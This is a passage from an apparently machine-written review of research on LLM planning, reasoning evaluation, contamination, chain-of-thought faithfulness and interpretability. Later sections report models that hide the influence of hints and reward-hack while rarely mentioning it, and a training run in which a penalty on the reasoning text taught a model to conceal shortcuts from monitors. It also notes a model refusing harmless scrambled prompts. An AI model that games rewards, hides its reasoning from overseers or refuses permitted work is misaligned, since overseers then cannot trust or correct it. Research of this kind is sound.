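With obfuscation, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in each group of domains, going from 104 to 97 in those it recognized and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't. If recognition explained its high score, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognize. Recognition may have helped a little, but Gemini didn't depend on it.

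Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing more of the names of facts and actions. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them.

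The model never refused to answer. It failed more often because it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions didn't hold. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 40 tasks. The 95% intervals are 52% to 80% for the original names and 26% to 55% for the fully renamed version. The overall decline is still fairly convincing because the tasks were otherwise identical.

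Qwen lost about 41% of its successes, a share similar to DeepSeek-R1's and far larger than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The tasks differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that dependence on familiar names is a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general. People do worse on Wason's four-card problem when the rule is arbitrary, and they would probably also plan worse if every word in the instructions were a random string, but neither study tested people.

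### Valid plans and shortest plans

Bohnet and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro's Blocksworld plans were as short as possible. In three of their four sets of tasks, no tower contained more than one of the blocks that the goal mentions. The length of the shortest plan is then

2 × (blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (goal blocks − 1).

Moving each obstructing block to the table takes two actions. Moving each goal block also takes two, except the bottom one, which stays where it is. In one task, block 3 has to go onto block 16. Seven blocks are on top of block 3 and three are on top of block 16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

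Gemini produced valid plans for 43 of the 124 tasks in these three sets, and 38 of those plans were as short as possible. When the researchers disguised the tasks as puzzles about rearranging the links in a network, it produced 41 valid plans. The success rate was low partly because the researchers kept making the tasks larger until the model failed, and some towers had hundreds of blocks.

In these tasks, the obvious method is to uncover each goal block and then build the tower. This gives a shortest plan, so a solver can find one without comparing alternatives. The short plans therefore don't establish the sophisticated reasoning that Bohnet and colleagues infer from them.

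The fourth set is a better test, because each tower contained two goal blocks and the obvious method was no longer the most efficient. Gemini found valid plans for 18 of 50 tasks, but only five of those plans were as short as possible. In a task with 12 towers, it used 182 actions when 152 were enough.

LAMA, the classical planner used for comparison, did worse overall, finding valid plans for 24 of the 174 tasks. However, it had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. On two of the smaller tasks in the fourth set, LAMA found a shortest plan and Gemini did not.

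### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a heated argument about planning in language models when they reported that reasoning models fail on puzzles above a certain size (*The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

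To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest disk, then moves the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

The models had to write out every move without using tools, and a single illegal move meant failure. They solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks or soon after. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they could have written more. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

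In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes roughly 330,000 tokens, but Apple allowed only 64,000. Some models also stopped deliberately. One wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, they nearly always got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

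His other main objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple had included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They defended their main result by pointing out that accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks, which need only 127 or 255 moves. Lawsen concedes that solutions of this length are well below the output limit and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could output. But with eight disks, the first mistake typically came at around move 40, whereas a model that merely stopped early would have left a correct but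 unfinished list.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Output limits therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The model did well, however, on river crossings that have a solution, even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That puzzle takes 197 crossings but almost no planning, because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. The model had much more trouble moving five pairs with a boat for three, because very few sequences work. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, which the models Apple tested had failed to solve, so that failure was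 not common to all reasoning models.

### Finding a plan, writing it out and carrying it out

Much of the dispute comes from treating three abilities as one: finding a method, writing out the steps in full, and carrying them out without losing track of the current state. The Tower of Hanoi requires little skill at finding a method. The solver can alternate between moving the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Someone who knows this rule can solve a puzzle of any size without thinking ahead, as long as they make no mistakes.

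The evidence from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle mostly concerns slips in carrying out a method, since some models fail even when they are given the method. A model that writes a correct program for the puzzle can express the method, but it may have remembered the program, which is one of the most common exercises in programming textbooks. Asking for a few moves at a time shortens the answers but may add a difficulty, because the model has to work out how to continue from the middle of the puzzle.

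*LEAD* (2026) describes a more precise way to locate the errors. The model receives the best strategy and has to write each move and the resulting state. If the move is wrong, the model has misapplied the strategy. If the move is right but the state is wrong, it has failed to track the disks' positions.

A sudden collapse in accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found that accuracy dropped sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually, while reliance on superficial patterns would fail abruptly.

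But their own formula for Hanoi contradicts this. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a model that gets each move right with probability *p* solves it with probability *p* raised to that power. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Accuracy would collapse in the same way for a careful person who made one mistake in a thousand moves.

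This doesn't explain all of Apple's results. A model that made a mistake every 40 moves or so would solve a five-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. Its error rate must have increased with the size of the puzzle. Perhaps more disks are harder to track, or the model had seen the solutions to small puzzles during training.

The corridor puzzles of Monti and colleagues isolate the last ability almost completely. Each is a Sokoban puzzle with a single box in a straight corridor, so the player only has to push in one direction the right number of times. Three reasoning models became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 moves, apparently because they miscounted the identical symbols representing the corridor. Stronger models wrote valid plans with hundreds of steps in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, so this is not a general limit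 on the length of plans. The corridor puzzles are another case in which a planning score reflects a more basic skill.

### From puzzles to open settings

The designers of a PDDL task specify the goal, the permitted actions, and every relevant object and fact, so a high score doesn't show that the solver could have worked these out itself. Someone organizing a colleague's leaving party, by contrast, has to decide what would make the party a success, find out who can come and what they eat, and change the plan if the restaurant cancels.

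In a second experiment, Monti and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe each corridor in PDDL so that a classical planner could find the solution. Only 7 of 320 runs produced syntax errors, but accuracy improved only modestly because the model often got the corridor's length wrong, and the planner then found a correct solution to the wrong problem. Describing the situation was a greater obstacle than finding the plan, even though the goal was exact and the whole map was visible, which is often not true in ordinary life.

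In another respect, everyday planning is easier than these tests. Most of the tests require a complete plan in advance, so one early error ruins everything after it. A person organizing a party sees the result of each step and can correct mistakes, unless they have done something irreversible, such as paying a nonrefundable deposit. A model that can't write 1,023 correct moves in a row might still manage a long project if it can check its progress.

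AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, is closer to this kind of planning, but its combined score is a poor measure of planning in particular. ARC-AGI-3 makes the solver explore an unfamiliar environment, but still within a game. A more direct test could leave out a fact that the plan depends on, such as the number of guests, and change another fact halfway through. Testers could record whether the system asks for the missing number before it books a table, and whether it revises only the parts of the plan that the change affects.

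## Telling reasoning from recall and shortcuts

In a perturbation test, the researcher changes a feature of a task that should affect the answer, or one that should not, and observes how the answers change. One example is replacing the names in a planning task with random strings.

Perturbation tests mostly aim to rule out contamination and shortcuts as explanations for a correct answer. Researchers can write new questions, change the surface details of old ones, or change the structure of old ones so that the original solution no longer works. New questions can't be answered by recalling particular answers, but any shortcut that works for the whole type of question will still work.

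### New questions of the same kind

Test questions easily get into training data because developers collect text from the web, where people post benchmarks and their solutions. Developers often delete passages that share long runs of words with a known test, but this misses paraphrases. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and many researchers suspected that memorization explained part of these high scores.

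To find out, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. They also used human tests to check whether the new problems were harder, since that could explain a lower score. When 19 people were shown four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In another test, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones in the same time.

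Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized the questions. Leading models scored about the same on both sets. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower but still solved over half of the new problems, so memorized answers explained only a small part of its score.

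The leading models may have avoided contamination, but Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that these models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of the effect, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for only that model. If this explanation is right, contamination inflates a score most when a model can't otherwise solve the problems.

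### New names, numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, although the difference was negligible for some, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

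Scores also varied between versions, with the best and worst of Gemma 2 9B's 50 scores more than 12 percentage points apart. Chance alone could produce a gap this large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any problem, its scores on sets of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically differ by about 18 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the scores of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary as much as Gemma's, but those of a child who got four in five problems right could. The higher scores on the original problems are better evidence of contamination than the variation is.

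Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems produced the most striking results. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details reduced the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small model, by over 65%, and significantly reduced that of o1-preview, one of the strongest models of the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

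Llama 3 8B did no better after it had seen eight solved problems that contained irrelevant details, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. At least for those two models, this weakens the argument that it is reasonable to look for a use for each fact because school problems seldom include useless ones.

Some later models do much better. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), researchers changed the same 100 problems in several ways. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash largely handled new wordings and formats, and only the older GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the researchers added distracting material.

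In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) made much stranger changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students. They reversed the words, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or alternated the words of two problems, and always told the model how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little accuracy, while the accuracy of open-weight models fell by up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception among the leading models because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

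*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a leading model. The average loss was almost 15 percentage points when the model reasoned before answering, and smaller when it didn't. On clean text, the model was about equally accurate in both modes. Errors can destroy information needed to solve a problem, which would explain some loss but not why the loss was larger with reasoning.

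### Familiar tasks with changed rules

A deeper change to a task alters a rule that people usually take for granted but keeps the general method. For *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues designed 11 of these "counterfactual" tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and programming in a language that counts from one instead of zero.

The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so "10" means nine. In 27 + 35, the last digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over. One writes 3, carries 1, and gets 63 instead of the usual 62. Carrying works the same way as in base 10, but memorized sums no longer help.

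When told to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. It gave the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time, so misunderstanding the notation can't explain most of the errors. It did better in base 8, at 60.2%, although 8 is further from 10. Base 8 is common in computing and base 9 is rare, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than closeness to base 10.

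With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose to 88.4%. On most of the tasks, models that did better under the usual rules also did better under the altered ones. Wu and colleagues therefore concluded that the same model can both reason and recite, to different degrees.

Newer models differ in how well they handle altered tasks. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict what short programs do. Changing the programs' inputs cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99% to about 80% but hardly affected Gemini 3 Pro or the smaller GPT-5 Nano. When an altered input made the program crash, GPT-5.2 correctly predicted the type of crash only 15% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5 Nano. Gemini 3 Pro managed only 49%, despite its stable accuracy on the first test.

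### Practice on a whole type of task

A model can also be familiar with a type of task without having seen any of the test items. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives an example from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model grid puzzles written as digits, without naming the test or the colours the digits stand for. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, and both match the colour code for ARC puzzles.

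The foundation believes that developers have, deliberately or not, trained models on a large share of the possible puzzles of this kind. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a secret puzzle will probably resemble something in the training data, so solving it will take less reasoning. Chollet and colleagues call such effects new forms of benchmark contamination.

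Gemini's knowledge of the colour code is strong evidence that its training data included ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that it was trained on millions of them. The public puzzles and programs for displaying them have been online for years, so the model could have learned the code from ordinary web text. Knowing the code also doesn't reveal the rule of a secret puzzle, which the model still has to work out.

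Whether this kind of practice invalidates the test depends on what the test is for. It isn't a problem for a company that wants software to solve grid puzzles. But Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, and by that definition a score earned through millions of practice puzzles indicates less intelligence than the same score from someone new to the puzzles. The foundation recommends making the secret tasks differ more from the public ones.

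### Two wordings of the same problem

A program can generate any number of new problems with known answers and adjustable difficulty. Jiang and Zhai used one in October 2026 for their problems about people standing in line. It puts between 4 and 1,024 people in a random order, shuffles the sentences about neighbouring pairs, and writes a question about the two people at the ends. The correct answer is "yes" for half the problems.

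The program then writes a second version with the same meaning. Some sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" become "Bob is behind Amy", and the order of the sentences changes again. Each model answered 200 of these pairs at every size. A pair can have three outcomes: both answers right (R), both wrong (D), or one right and one wrong (U). As shares of all the pairs, they add up to one:

R + D + U = 1

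Average accuracy is R + U/2, because a split pair contains one correct answer out of two. The table shows GPT-4.1's results for the smallest and largest problems. The last column shows what the results for 1,024 people would be if the model had the same accuracy but its errors on the two wordings were unrelated.

| | 4 people | 1,024 people | 1,024 people, unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right (R) | 97.0% | 56.8% | 53.4% |
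| Both wrong (D) | 0.5% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| Split (U) | 2.5% | 32.7% | 39.3% |
| Average accuracy | 98.3% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 73.1%, but it answered both wordings correctly for only 56.8% of the problems. Its answers to the two wordings agreed only slightly more often than they would have if its errors were unrelated, so much of the inconsistency could be general unreliability on long problems. The wording did have some effect. Shuffling the sentences changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points, while also rewriting all of them with "behind" lowered it by a further 9.1 points.

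Similar accuracy on two wordings can also hide a lot of inconsistency. Averaged over all sizes, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the other, but got both right in only 54.6% of pairs. Changing the wording turned many right answers wrong and a similar number of wrong answers right. Consistency alone isn't enough either, because a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent but wrong half the time.

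On problems with up to 1,024 people, written reasoning removed most of the inconsistency between GPT-5.4's answers to the two wordings. On average, the answers agreed in 79.2% of pairs with no written reasoning, 96.0% at low reasoning effort and 99.4% at high effort. In a separate set of problems with 2,048 people, the answers agreed in 67% of pairs even at high effort.

Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that these results don't measure multistep reasoning, because the question can be answered from one sentence about either end of the line. The errors may come from failing to find that sentence among a thousand others, or from misreading "behind". A question about two people in the middle of the line would test multistep reasoning better.

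### Invented languages

Jiang and Zhai also replaced "in front of" and "behind" with made-up words. Every model did poorly with these, even when the instructions explained how the two words were related. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, September 2026) goes further, using entire invented languages. Its title refers to a 2021 description of language models as systems that string words together without regard to meaning. The study tested a strong version of this idea, that surface patterns such as which words tend to occur together can explain everything models do.

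The study described each language in ordinary English and gave no examples of correct output. The rules were designed to conflict with the usual patterns of text, so imitating those patterns would produce the wrong answer. The study tested five setups: GPT-4o, the open models OLMo and Llama, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. Each produced 50 outputs per task.

In one group of tasks, the researchers asked for an ordinary English story, then for an ordinary story from a prompt that also listed rare letter pairs, and finally for a story in a language built from those pairs. The rare pairs made up a median of 0%, 0.2% and 57% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories, respectively. Merely repeating text from the prompt would not produce such a large difference between the second and third tasks.

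Another group required an extra, irrelevant verb beside each main verb. Related words usually appear together in English, but every model chose less similar pairs when the instructions also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In the first, about 15 rules governed vocabulary, word order and grammar, and the ending *-qw* marked the past tense in one language and the future in the other. All five did better than random strings on this task. In the second, the correct answer used digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with written reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen3 sometimes produced an exact translation.

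Zimmerman and colleagues checked for contamination by searching eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the phrases, in unrelated contexts. GPT-4o's developers have not published its training data, so the search can't rule out contamination for that model, but the languages are odd enough that copying is unlikely.

An exact translation under 15 or more unfamiliar rules is hard to explain as surface pattern matching, and one such result is enough to refute the claim that models do nothing else. The study doesn't show how often models follow unfamiliar rules in general, and the models it tested are now old. Zimmerman and colleagues attribute their results to abstraction and explicitly don't claim to have shown reasoning. The poor scores on the second translation suggest that most of the models depended heavily on familiar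 forms, though that task also had more rules.

### Whether fragility rules out reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that irrelevant details changed models' answers. They inferred that models don't reason, since such details shouldn't change a conclusion that follows from the logic of a problem. The same argument would imply that people can't reason, which few would accept. People do far better on Wason's four-card problem when it concerns drinking ages than when it concerns letters and numbers, and they accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

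One defence of the inference is that people's lapses are milder, and that an adult with time and paper wouldn't subtract the small kiwis. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from people solving the same altered problems. Golikov and colleagues call their scrambled texts trivial for a person to decode with pen and paper, and Wu and colleagues expect people to adapt to unfamiliar rules given enough time. Both statements are assumptions, not experimental results. The defence has some support from the shuffled alphabets, where researchers did test people and found that they did better than GPT-4 did without code.

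The altered problem may also be harder. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, or $31 in total. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25% off bills above $10, so the call costs $24 before the discount and $18 after it. Anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them on the longer version because it has more steps. Base 9 may be harder than base 10 for a similar reason, since sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average.

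Difficulty can even come from outside the problem. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unrelated, unaltered problems in a row and scored only the last. Open-weight models did worse on that problem than when given it alone. Since they could often solve such problems, their failures after a long stretch of other work reflect performance more than competence.

A drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence of recall or shortcuts only if the altered problem is equally hard and the model has attempted it. Even then, the size of the drop matters. A model that could only recite answers would get almost no two-digit sums right in base 9. GPT-4 got 38.6% right, far more than guessing would produce, so its ability was only partly tied to base 10.

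### Changes that should and shouldn't matter

Most of these tests check whether a model's answers stay the same when irrelevant features change. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that researchers should also check whether its behaviour shifts in the right way when relevant features change, because a model that has grasped the relevant idea should do both.

The pencil problem illustrates the difference. A shop has 5 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 17, leaving 43. Replacing the pencils with candles, or adding that the boxes are blue, should not change the answer. If the shop instead receives 17 more pencils, the answer should become 77. A model that has memorized "43" passes the first test but fails the second, while one that subtracts every number after the multiplication may fail both.

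Under this approach, a lower score on a harder variant doesn't necessarily count against a model, because its answers may still change in the way the altered structure requires. That would suggest the model is reusing the same idea. The tester has to decide in advance which changes are relevant, which can be difficult outside mathematics. The colour of a box doesn't affect how many pencils are left, but the colour of a pill might matter to a patient who has to tell two medicines apart.

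Kim and Kim apply the same principle to evidence that a model encounters while working. Suppose a model playing an unfamiliar game assumes that red tiles are dangerous and blue tiles are safe, then steps on a red tile without harm. It should revise its assumption about red tiles and keep the one about blue tiles, which nothing has contradicted. Another model might ignore what happened, keep trying new sequences of moves, and eventually win as well. To tell them apart, a tester would have to limit both to the same number of attempts and compare what each proposes before and after the surprise. Kim and Kim propose this kind of test for ARC-AGI-3, whose score depends on how many actions a player needs and doesn't directly measure what the player learned from them.

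## What written reasoning and internal activity show

Researchers use perturbation tests to infer how a model probably works by comparing its answers to related problems. They can also look for direct evidence of how it reached a particular answer in its chain of thought, in grades for the individual steps of that chain, and in measurements of activity inside the network.

### Faithfulness and the hint experiment

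A model's chain of thought may not show how the model found its answer. Researchers call written steps faithful if they reflect the process that produced the answer, whether or not the steps are correct. For example, if a model writes that 5 × 12 is 50 and then uses the 50, the step is faithful despite the error. If a model has memorized the answer 43 and then writes a correct calculation that leads to it, the steps are unfaithful.

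The hint experiment tests faithfulness without looking inside the model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, such as B. They then ask it again with a hint that favours another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D." If the model switches to D, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. If the hint changes 30 of 100 answers to the suggested option, and the model mentions the hint in 12 of those 30 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 40%.

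Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they planted cues such as an expert's opinion or a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. When a cue favoured a wrong answer, the models often wrote an argument for that answer.

Those models came before today's reasoning models. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

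Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to someone's opinion, but 35.5% of those that suggested the model had already given a particular answer.

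These percentages depend on the method used to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. In related work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three classification methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about someone's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. The large differences between models are therefore more reliable than any exact rate, and rates from different studies aren't strictly comparable.

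Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the working. The keyword search also counts cases where a model mentions the professor only to disagree.

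### When a model doesn't mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network performs many operations in parallel, so no short text could list everything that influenced the result. The three small open models in their main experiments omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. But when the researchers replaced these chains of thought with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, which shows that the text was helping to produce those answers even though it omitted the hint.

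They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to start by listing evidence for D, and that list might then lead it to choose D. The written argument would be a real cause of the answer, but it would still mislead a reader who wanted to know why the model chose D, because without the professor's opinion the model would have argued for B.

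In another experiment, the researchers generated many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma 3 model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. This standard is lenient, since a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach about the same figure. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in hidden metadata or a visual mark. Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that included it, which is further evidence against the idea that models simply lack room to mention it.

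Researchers can alter a model's written steps to test more directly whether it uses them. Suppose a model has written that the shop has 60 pencils, and a researcher changes this to 70 before the model continues. If the model answers 53, it has used the altered text. If it answers 43, it may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this method and finds that the influence of the written steps depends on the task's difficulty.

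### Penalties on written reasoning

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, and it may learn to get the reward by a shortcut. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write code that passes the tests without fixing the fault. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where such shortcuts earned rewards. The models learned to use them but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

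Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% by the end. The run was not part of any production model.

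Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the model's vocabulary would have thought its behaviour was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the beginning, it took 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

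In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The size of the effect could differ in a larger run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the result to explain why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Some models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reposts a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", in which a network reuses some of its layers before it produces the next token. This extra computation produces no text, so even a faithful chain of thought could cover a smaller part of the model's reasoning.

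### Grading each step

A grader can check whether each written step is correct, rather than whether the steps caused the answer. Suppose a model writes that 5 × 12 = 70 and that 70 − 17 = 43. The errors cancel out, so a test that marks only the answer would give full credit. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses a rubric that labels this a "lucky guess" and has other labels for skipped steps and for reasoning that appears to have been built backwards from the answer.

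The grader may be a person, a program like the proof checker in ProofGrid, or another model. Developers train process reward models to judge whether individual steps are valid or useful, and can use those judgments to train other models. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues found that for mathematics, feedback on each step worked better than feedback on final answers.

Small grading errors add up in long solutions. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it will mark an error in about a third of flawless 20-step solutions. A more basic limitation is that a step can be valid without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A model that has memorized the answer 43 and then writes out the standard calculation will get full marks for every step. Kim and Kim point out that valid steps also don't show whether the model would revise an early assumption if later evidence contradicted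 it.

### Texas between Dallas and Austin

Researchers can examine the network itself instead of relying on the text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Individual neurons often serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. This second network has 30 million units called features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

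When prompted to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku wrote "Austin" without any written reasoning. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or associated Dallas directly with Austin. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". A more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this route.

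The trace described the imitation network, so the researchers tested Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell and the model named other state capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had identified with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

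Changing the Texas features changed the answer, so those features affect it. Observation alone could not have shown this, because the features might become active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas without affecting the answer. The new answer, "Sacramento", would be expected if the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, whereas random damage to the network could have produced any number of mistakes.

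However, the interventions were often unnaturally strong. In one experiment, the researchers had to raise the relevant features to six times their usual activity to make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms. Such results show that a feature can control the answer, but they are weaker evidence of how much it contributes under normal conditions.

*ADAG* (2026) reports very similar two-step processing in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. This is compatible with the failures of Balesni and colleagues' models on two-hop questions. Those questions combined newly learned facts, whereas facts about Dallas and Texas are common in training text.

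In a medical example, Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a mild headache and nausea, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for, but didn't ask for a diagnosis. Haiku suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of pre-eclampsia (a dangerous complication of pregnancy). When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, Haiku instead suggested decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats this as evidence that Haiku had connected the symptoms through a diagnosis rather than just associating one symptom with another.

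### A rhyme chosen before the line

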